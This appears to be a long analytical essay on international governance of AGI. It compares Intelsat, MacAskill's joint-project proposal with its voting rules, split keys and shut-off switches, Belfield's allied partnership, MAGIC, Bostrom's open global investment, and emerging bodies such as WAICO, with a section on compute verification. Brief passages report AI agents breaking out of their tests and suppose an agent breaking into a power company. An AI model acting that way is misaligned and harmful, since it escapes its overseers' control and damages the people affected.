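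A simple majority would have given the allies no influence, so 14 kinds of important decision required 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, which meant at least some European support. For decisions about budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

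COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to build it. Members received a return on their investment and free access to the inventions. Their companies won contracts in proportion to that investment if they offered a competitive price and quality. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the whole world in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The allies accepted American control partly because the agreements were temporary. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT by 1979 and made it easier to set up regional systems. Competition from those systems and later from undersea cables weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

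### Where satellites differ from AGI

Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share a technology it could have developed alone. MacAskill and Hadshar find no substantial foreign pressure behind the decision to share it. American officials thought the country would gain more from a network that other countries helped run.

Intelsat's satellites could do little to help a member break its promises. Armed forces also built separate satellites for their secrets, so Intelsat could remain mostly commercial. By contrast, the same AGI that designs medicines could plan a cyberattack, and American export rules might forbid sharing it even with an ally.

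The United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML builds chipmaking machines that nobody else can make, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best chips. This gives allies a better bargaining position than the Europeans had in 1964, though it could also slow the negotiations.

The temporary agreements are the hardest part to copy. The United States had good reasons to give up its majority as promised, because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink and still needed other countries to provide ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. A country whose AGI could replace foreign workers and chip factories might no longer need anyone's cooperation when the time came to renegotiate. Forethought similarly asks whether anyone could enforce a commitment once one member had a decisive advantage.

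### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill turned the comparison into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He says many of the details are probably wrong, but that a concrete plan is easier to criticise.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, even though TSMC is based there, to make it easier for China to join later. He admits that this group is unfair to most of the world but thinks the United States might not accept a broader one.

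The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would stop other frontier training in their territory. Countries that didn't join could be "in good standing" if they did no frontier training and didn't attack members. They could buy access to the models, and would receive some of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut all other countries off from AI-related trade.

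| Who holds the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Half of the 10% would go to countries in equal amounts and half according to population. If the project made $1 trillion in annual profit, the 10% would be worth about $12 for each person on Earth. That is not much, but the profits from AGI could be far larger.

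Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project had to raise that much, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders an average of about $19 billion each. For those eight, that would be a fairly low price for a say in AGI, as long as the voting rules gave them one.

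### What the votes would allow

A country's votes would match its equity. Ordinary decisions would need more than half the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could pass or block any of them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, and the United States could block these too, because the other shareholders together have only 48%.

To pass a major decision, the United States would need almost 15 percentage points of the vote from other members. The eight other founders hold 15 between them, for a total of 67%, just above the required 66.7%. If one founder of average size voted no, the proposal would fail unless some later members supported it.

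As a further safeguard in MacAskill's summary, at least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to a major decision. His draft treaty, in an appendix to the same proposal, omits this rule, so the United States could pass a major decision with the votes of later members even if every other founder objected.

The draft also leaves open which shares count, which could change the result completely. Companies can buy equity but can't vote, and countries outside the project apparently can't vote either. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages, so much of it might not have an owner at first.

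| Equity that counts in a vote | United States alone | United States and all other founders |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 23% for later members | 67.5% | 87% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 58% | 74% |
| Only the founders' equity | 78% | 100% |

In the second and fourth rows, the United States has a two-thirds majority by itself. The six-founder rule would still restrain it, but the draft treaty leaves that rule out. MacAskill surely doesn't intend this, and one added sentence could fix it by counting unsold and non-voting shares as votes against. Still, the omission shows how much the allies' influence depends on the six-founder rule.

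In both versions, major decisions include the limits on the AI's basic values, the release of weights and the deployment of a model. The draft adds several more, including the choice of company, treaty amendments and enforcement, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. In 1946, Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto.

Neither list includes a decision to pause training. The project would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes, and that policy might require a pause in some circumstances. Unless it did, the US government could continue training even if every ally voted to stop.

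### Split keys and shut-off switches

Voting rules matter little if the host country can seize the computers. MacAskill would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. He would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing as one way to split a secret key among countries so that several of them must cooperate to recover it. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line that starts at a height of 7. The line reaches 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three, and each country receives one of these points. Any two points determine the line and so its starting height,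 which is the key, but a single point fits a line with any starting height. With a curve that takes six points to determine, any six of nine founding countries could recover the key, while any five would learn nothing about it.

This would protect stored weights well, but it would be less useful while the model was running, because the chips need the unlocked weights. A government with soldiers in the data centre might then copy the weights from the chips, unless the chips were very well protected.

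MacAskill's other safeguard is a switch that lets the leadership of any founding country shut down the data centres. Error, hacking or bad faith could also trigger any of the nine switches. If each switch had a 2% chance of this in a given year, independent of the others, the project would have a 17% chance of at least one unwarranted shutdown that year. That risk may be acceptable, since people can restart a data centre but can't recall stolen weights.

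The United States might refuse to let New Zealand turn off its computers. MacAskill offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If those fractions matched the founders' investments, the other eight could together destroy 22% of the chips. The United States would lose some money and time, but this probably wouldn't stop a government that already had AGI. The switches and the divided weights don't appear in the draft treaty.

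### Belfield's four institutions and MAGIC

Belfield proposes a slower approach, with four institutions that build on each other. Countries would first regulate domestic training runs above a certain size. An international agency would then set common standards and check that countries applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would stop selling large numbers of advanced chips to any country that the agency hadn't found compliant. Finally, the United States, its allies and AI companies would form a partnership to train the most advanced models.

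His model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter jet, which several allies helped fund while the United States stayed in charge. Belfield points out that the F-35 is notorious for delays and excessive costs. The partnership would start with a pilot project. If the pilot worked, chipmakers would sell the partnership their best chips first, and perhaps exclusively, until private laboratories had little choice but to join.

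Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one.

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure against theft | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

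These rankings are one researcher's judgements and don't show how large the differences are. The allied project's top ranking for avoiding misuse is also hard to reconcile with how Belfield expects it to work. The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting its allies, who would have no formal vote. They could complain or leave, but leaving would do little to restrain a government that already had the model and the data centres.

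Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a much stricter arrangement, in which MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work in a highly secure facility in a neutral place such as Singapore, and every signatory would share the benefits. Its researchers would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. They would then expand the models slowly, and stop if they couldn't prove the next step safe.

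Everyone else would have to stay below a limit on the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). MAGIC's suggested limit is 10^24, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The limit in MacAskill's draft is 10^27, a thousand times higher, and members could ask for permission to exceed it.

| | MacAskill's project | Belfield's partnership | MAGIC |
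|---|---|---|---|
| China | Can join later | Excluded | Welcome, and could help to lead it |
| Who decides | Members, by equity, with an American veto | The United States, after consulting others | Not specified |
| Location | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | United States | One neutral site |
| Rival projects | Need approval above 10^27 operations | Struggle to buy the best chips | Illegal above 10^24 operations |

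A neutral site and a mandate for caution would make MAGIC less threatening to China than an American project. However, Hausenloy and colleagues leave out the rules for deciding when a model is safe enough, which governments would argue about most. They also set aside whether governments would agree to the ban. *Taking control* (2023) presents MAGIC as global democratic oversight, but a consortium that included authoritarian governments would be only partly democratic.

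Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several other problems. A limit on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering the limit. Separate research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed facility. A technique that made small models safer and more capable could be dangerous if someone applied it to the largest ones, so MAGIC might have to keep its safety research secret even from members.

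Governments that could enforce such a ban might not want a joint project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which countries would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. This avoids the question of who would control it, but gives countries less to gain from signing.

### Whether a coalition would resist dictatorship

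MacAskill gives two reasons to expect a group of democracies to be safer than a single democracy. First, each member would fear domination by the others and demand checks on the project. Second, would-be dictators are fairly unusual among leaders of democracies, so the typical leader in a group is less likely to be one than any particular leader is.

If each founding country has an independent 10% chance of choosing a leader who would use AGI to seize power, the chance that at least five of the nine have such a leader is only about 0.1%. But this calculation gives every leader equal weight. MacAskill's voting rules give the American president control of every ordinary decision, so the risk for those decisions is still 10%.

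The major decisions offer better protection, because other founders could refuse to approve an AI that was loyal to one person or country. They would also have experts inside the project who could look for hidden loyalties. Their involvement would restore some of the scrutiny lost when rival companies merge. A president who wanted sole control would probably have to break the treaty openly, which might alert Congress and the courts as well as the allies.

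The outcome of a joint project would depend on who held the computers, and the project can't fully avoid choosing between secrecy and power for the allies. Belfield would keep the data centres in the United States, guarded by American agencies, which is good for secrecy but leaves the allies with nothing to withhold. MacAskill's arrangement gives the allies more power but also gives spies more sites to attack.

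Involving more governments would also mean more people could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, probably the most important Soviet spy at Los Alamos, was a British citizen. But several of the other atomic spies were Americans, so excluding the allies wouldn't have kept the secret.

### Whether a joint project would ease the race

A joint project would end racing among its members if they obeyed the ban on training outside the project. It might also have a larger lead over outsiders, because it would combine American companies with the countries that supply their chips. MacAskill hopes the project would use this lead to slow down at the most dangerous moments, even if only for a few months.

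To get that lead, he would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts because he expects AI systems to do most of the safety research once they are about as capable as human researchers, making extra time at that stage worth more than extra time now. The argument is reasonable if the project slows down later. But the United States could refuse to slow down, and a government that had just spent $520 billion to get ahead might not want to wait.

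Belfield thinks China would fear a surprise attack less from a joint project than from a national one, because a president would struggle to hide the planning from allies. The partners would also have to tell each other when they started a large training run, and they could pass some of this information to China. Both points seem right, but China would also face a bloc that controlled nearly all the world's advanced chips, with no supplier outside it.

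MacAskill would let China join, receive profits and buy frontier chips if it stopped its own frontier training and accepted an American veto over every major decision. This is a better offer than Baruch made Stalin, because China would gain something at the start, but it would still lock in the American lead. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival network in 1971, which stayed very small and did no harm. An excluded China could do far more damage by racing to build AGI first, stealing the project's model weights or attacking its data centres.

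A UN-led project would be more likely to include China than a coalition of democracies would, and MacAskill agrees that it would be more legitimate. He still prefers the coalition because a UN project would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could get stuck in the Security Council.

Decisions can stall in a smaller group too. Intelsat's 60-day wait was harmless when a satellite took years to build. MacAskill thinks AI could one day become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At a steady rate, it would improve more than sixfold in 60 days, so members could still be debating one model when a much more capable one was ready. American control of ordinary decisions avoids some of this delay, but only by giving the allies less influence.

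### Why the United States might join

The American government would need a reason to share something it could probably build alone. Allies could offer money, researchers and a guaranteed supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus to avoid depending on Boeing. Belfield doubts that a rival project would be credible, partly because Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence.

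MacAskill thinks these threats would be more believable if governments expected superintelligence soon, because every country left out would fear losing all its power. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a very important but ordinary technology, like electricity. In that case, the main attraction of a joint project would be sharing the cost. That attraction is weak while private investors are willing to pay, and the government would be giving up some control for money it might not need.

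### MacAskill's growing doubts

MacAskill tentatively called an international project feasible and the most desirable way to manage the arrival of superintelligence. His main worries were that nobody had tried anything like it, that it might be bureaucratic and make poor decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. The project would itself have a monopoly and would remove much of the competition that exposes mistakes. Hiring several companies instead of one could preserve some of that competition.

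He has since become more hesitant, as he explains in a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less explosively than he had feared, and that companies will solve alignment because their customers want AI that follows instructions. He doesn't plan to continue this line of research.

If he is right that progress will be more gradual, other countries and regulators will have more time to respond to a leading company, and a worldwide monopoly will be harder to justify. His hope about commercial incentives seems less well supported, since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their tests months after he published the proposal in January 2026. However, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for that hope.

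MacAskill still thinks governments should have a good plan ready in case a crisis suddenly makes a joint project possible. Planning takes few resources, and the gaps in his draft treaty show why it is worth doing early. Negotiators working in a panic could easily leave out the six-founder rule or the shut-off switches, and the allies might not notice until they needed these safeguards.

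## Shared ownership of companies and looser international bodies

MacAskill's joint project would need nine governments to sign a treaty, stop the training of rival models in their own countries and raise perhaps $1 trillion. Other proposals would require much less. Governments could let foreigners buy stakes in existing companies, or set up bodies that study AI, pass on warnings and agree on standards without owning anything.

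### Bostrom's open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more publicly listed companies develop AGI. People and governments anywhere could buy shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could forbid them to release a model or train a better one. In return, it would promise not to nationalise them, single them out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

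He describes this as an improved version of the status quo and holds the idea without great conviction. He also takes no position on how many companies there should be. Several companies would compete with each other, while a single one could slow down for safety without losing to a rival. Governments might bring about a single company by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. That would bring back most of the dangers of a monopoly, though shareholders rather than a president would be in control.

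In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, but classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Founders could receive class C shares. No country could own more than perhaps 20% of the company.

Under such a scheme, a shareholder's portion of the votes can differ greatly from their portion of the profits. If class A made up 90% of the shares, class B 9% and class C 1%, the class C holders would receive 1% of the profits and cast 85% of the votes. The 20% limit would mean little unless it applied to votes as well as shares. The scheme would also need a sharp change in American policy, because the committee that reviews foreign investment can already block a large minority stake.

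### What would stop the host from taking over

Foreign investors would have to trust the host country's promises, and Bostrom thinks American property law would give them more assurance than a treaty. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. Even when a treaty has been ratified, American courts follow a later act of Congress that contradicts it. By contrast, foreign shareholders have a constitutional right to compensation for seized property and can sue to enforce it.

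However, compensation protects an investor's money, not its say over AGI. One of Bostrom's own examples shows this. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868 and seized them after gold was discovered. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal taking and awarded $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. A government that lost its votes in an AGI company might also find money an inadequate substitute. The United States can also freeze foreigners' assets during a national security crisis, which is when a rival would most want to use them.

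Bostrom therefore suggests physical obstacles too. The company could keep some data centres and model weights abroad, so that no single government could seize everything. It could also give each of M countries a cryptographic key for sending regular signed messages to its American data centres, which would run only while at least N countries kept sending them. With nine countries and N set at four, the data centres would keep running if five countries stopped, but shut down if a sixth did.

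This arrangement is much less likely to cause an accidental shutdown than MacAskill's switches, any one of which could stop his project. If each country independently had a 2% chance of making a mistake each year, the yearly chance of an unwarranted shutdown would be roughly one in 200 million, compared with 17% for his switches. But six governments would have to act together against the United States, which could put pressure on each of them. The keys would also control only the data centres that contained the lock, so a government that had copied the weights could run them elsewhere.

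### The dual veto

Under Bostrom's model, a dangerous plan would need approval from both the company and the host government, which he calls a dual veto. In a state project, it would need only the government's approval.

The company's veto is weak if it has competitors, because the government can turn to one of them, as the Pentagon did when it signed with OpenAI. Bostrom accepts that if one company gives up a harmful but profitable product, another may sell it. A single company would have a stronger veto, but the government would also have more reason to override it.

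The events of June 2026 suggest that breaking it might be easy. The Commerce Department's export order made Anthropic switch off its two best models without nationalising anything, raising a tax or forcing anyone to sell shares. The order would not have broken any of the three promises that Bostrom wants from the host. It also barred foreigners from using the models, so a foreign shareholder could have owned part of an AI that they weren't allowed to use. Bostrom recognises that the host might restrict sales abroad and that rivals might therefore keep their own projects going.

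Bostrom expects AI to develop too fast for ordinary regulation, so he suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, or a public-private partnership. Officials would learn of problems sooner, but two vetoes are most useful when the company and the government judge independently. A company that worked with the president's staff every day might rarely refuse them anything. And neither side would use its veto if both wanted to develop AI faster than China.

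### Who would own it and who would control it

Bostrom argues that shareholding would be fairer than a national project, and compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction p of humanity owns something in equal parts and everyone else owns none of it, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2% of humanity, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership, which is very unequal, but slightly less so by this measure than an American project would be.

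The ranking reverses at the top of the distribution. If 4.2% of humanity held the national project in equal parts, the best-placed 1% of humanity would hold 24% of it. The richest 1% already own almost half the world's wealth, and company shares are more concentrated than other wealth. Bostrom is right that shares would reach many more countries, but they would also give the very rich a much larger portion.

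The Gini coefficient is a worse measure of influence, because whoever has more than half the votes wins every decision that needs a simple majority, however evenly the other shareholders divide the rest. In Anthropic's flotation, for example, a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. If the other 49.9% were spread around the world as share ownership is today, the coefficient for votes would be 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.96, the same as for the national project. Even that figure understates the inequality, since the founders could outvote everyone else combined.

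| | National project owned equally by Americans | Company with shares spread as they are today | The same company, with 50.1% of votes held by founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.96 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.95–0.96, for votes |
| Portion held by the best-placed 1% of humanity | 24% | Probably half or more | Probably three-quarters or more of the votes |

Many people also own shares through funds, whose managers vote for them. Three American firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large companies that make up the S&P 500. Bostrom compares fund managers to elected representatives, who also decide on other people's behalf. However, citizens have one vote each whatever their income, while people with no money to invest have no fund manager to represent them.

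Shared ownership of companies does best at distributing money. Governments would tax part of the profits and spend some of the revenue on people who own no shares. But most of the tax on the company itself would go to the host country, which gives other countries a reason to prefer a joint project like Intelsat, where they might negotiate better terms.

### What readers objected to

Bostrom answered objections after the paper appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. One reader objected that the model would give enormous wealth and influence to founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. The reader had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid contributing to existential risk. By the time of the discussion, the company was planning to raise money at a $170 billion valuation. Bostrom replied that society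 should be reluctant to confiscate gains that people made under the existing rules. A government could still add, for example, 10 percentage points to the tax rate on gains above $1 trillion.

That addresses the complaint about wealth better than the complaint about influence, because a founder who paid the extra tax could keep every class C share and its votes.

Another reader worried that executives would use AI to serve themselves, as when xAI apparently tilted its Grok chatbot towards the Republican Party. Bostrom replied that officials and heads of charities also abuse their positions, and asked why companies should be worse. One answer, from Forethought, is that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for controlling political power. Shareholders mostly need protection from executives who waste their money, but other people would need protection from an AGI company even if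 its shareholders were happy with it.

A third objection was that China protects investors poorly, so the model might not work there. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. He is right, but this concession weakens his claim that the model is geographically neutral. He told readers who wanted to stop AGI altogether that he doesn't offer the model as a way to do that, and that he thinks people are more likely to align AI than to shut it down.

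He also hopes that rivals who own part of an American project will be less desperate to beat it. The 2013 race model that he helped to write gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. When two teams had maximum enmity and neither knew its own or the other's capability, the chance of disaster was 50%. If each side owned enough of the other's project to reduce enmity from 1 to 0.8, each would choose a safety level of 0.625, and the chance of disaster would fall to 37.5%. But dividends can reduce enmity only to the extent that the rivalry is about money, so they would do little to reassure a government that fears military defeat.

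### Five looser bodies

Bostrom thinks an international framework for safe AI could develop gradually around the companies. Several governments and the UN have started to build parts of one. Some parts use multi-stakeholder governance, in which companies, researchers and civil society share the rule-making with governments, and others involve only governments.

The UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report on AI's capabilities and risks. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet with companies and other groups. It held its first session in July 2026. International law professor Magliveras (2026) points out that neither body can produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

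The network of national AI safety institutes is more technical. It began in November 2024 with the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya but not China. The members compare methods and have tested models together. The network can't order a developer to do anything, and most of its members also rely on developers in their own countries to grant access voluntarily. The EU's AI Office is the exception, but its powers come from EU law.

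China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its 29 original signatories included Russia, Brazil and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. None belonged to the G7 or the EU (The Business Times' *Waico*). It has since grown to 38 signatories, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China ratified the agreement on 6 November. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join.

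The agreement covers only civilian AI. As Magliveras describes it, WAICO will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, coordinate standards and encourage open-source development. Its listed functions don't include inspecting or punishing anyone. A Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Council can meet with two-thirds of the membership, so if only 20 of the original 29 members attended, 14 could pass a decision. WAICO can also accept money from companies, so a developer might help pay for the body that writes its standards.

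WAICO has held its first summit in Beijing. The most concrete result reported in Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* is Iran's proposal for that department. Nearly all of WAICO's signatories lack a frontier developer, so strict rules would mostly bind China. Such rules could be valuable if China wanted to restrain its own laboratories, but China could do that without an international organisation.

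The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, are launching their own dialogue. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country notify the other of national security incidents involving AI. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that American export controls were not on the agenda. Bessent announced that the dialogue would start in November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week after his announcement, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

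A working channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that the break-in wasn't an attack. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach. Prompt warnings would therefore depend on requiring companies to report such incidents to their own government quickly.

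Britain has the broadest ambition. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers should report risks and incidents, and independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should serve the public, and it should stay out of the hands of criminals. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

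The American position is an obstacle. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His officials had begun discussing shared threats with China that month, so his opposition may not be absolute. But G20 agreements aren't legally binding, so a president who signed the compact could still ignore it.

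| Body | Members | What it can do | Record by early December 2026 | Can it stop a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members can join the dialogue | Publish assessments and hold discussions | First dialogue session in July | No |
| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Compare methods and run joint tests | Several joint tests | No, though the EU can under its own law |
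| WAICO | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | Coordinate standards and share civilian technology | Signed in July, first summit held | No |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Discuss risks and, eventually, exchange warnings | Launched in November | No |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if its members agree | Set common principles | Four aims announced by Britain | No |

### What verification would add

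Governments could rely much more on a loose agreement if they could check that others were keeping it. Chips are the easiest place to start, because so few companies make the best ones. These companies could register each chip when they sold it, and inspectors could count the chips at declared data centres. If inspectors found far fewer chips than had been registered, that would suggest a secret project.

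Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10^27 operations, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 100,000 hidden chips would need about nine and a half months to reach the limit. Inspectors who counted the chips every three months would have time to notice. Faster chips or a lower limit would give them less time.

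A declared data centre could also break the rules, so inspectors would need to know what its chips were doing. A developer could save copies of the model throughout training, along with the data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors would choose some of the stretches between copies at random, repeat the calculations, and check whether they got nearly the same result. If the developer had falsified 1% of the stretches, checking 300 random stretches would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The inspectors could do this on isolated computers inside the data centre, so the model and its data would never leave the building. They would also have to compare the records with how heavily the chips had been used, in case the developer had left out a training run.

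These checks wouldn't have to be perfect. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance its rival is complying, and an inspection catches 80% of cheats and never accuses an honest state, one clean inspection would raise its confidence to 83%, and a second, independent one to 96%. In the trust dilemma between the United States and China, a government moderately afraid of losing needed 58% confidence and a terrified one needed 93%, so one clean inspection would be enough for the first and two for the second.

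Inspectors who only count chips and operations could miss important changes, since a developer might make an existing model much more capable by using it differently. They would also struggle to verify that a model was safe. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. For now, an agreement to limit the size of training runs would be much easier to enforce than the Manchester Compact's main principle that AI must stay under human control.

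Detected violations must also have consequences. Belfield proposes that other countries stop selling chips to a state that breaks the rules. A country that makes its own chips would suffer less, so in the long run the threat would work better against most WAICO members than against China.

### Whether small bodies can grow in time

People who favour modest bodies think these bodies can make it easier to create stronger ones later. Institutes that have tested models together already share methods and contacts, so they could become an inspectorate much faster than a new organisation could. Magliveras suggests that if WAICO produced binding principles, the UN could hardly ignore them when drafting its own. Governments may also agree to a warning channel when they would reject inspections, and then find after a serious incident that warnings aren't enough.

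Critics doubt that there is time. Bostrom thinks the UN's proposals could eventually lead to something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but judging from history, he expects this to take many years or decades. The first session of the UN's Global Dialogue came 22 months after its Pact for the Future, which called for more cooperation on AI. The Council of Europe concluded a binding convention on AI in September 2024. By August 2026, according to Magliveras, fewer than half the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. Burnham wants agreement on his compact at a summit in November 2027, but has said that the world can't wait that long to act.

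The bodies could also diverge. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* notes that WAICO is seen as a competitor to Pax Silica, a US initiative to protect AI and chip supply chains from China. If each bloc developed its own standards and inspectors, neither would have much reason to trust the other's findings. China's foreign ministry has already dismissed American executives' calls to slow AI development as "fear-mongering".

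The critics have the better argument if AGI is only a year or two away, because none of these bodies is likely to have inspectors by then. If AGI is five or ten years away, the advocates' hopes look more reasonable, especially for bodies that do technical work. Within about three years of its founding, Britain's institute was finding flaws in the best American models. The US-China channel could become useful sooner, since the two governments would only need to name the officials who receive warnings and require companies to report incidents within days.
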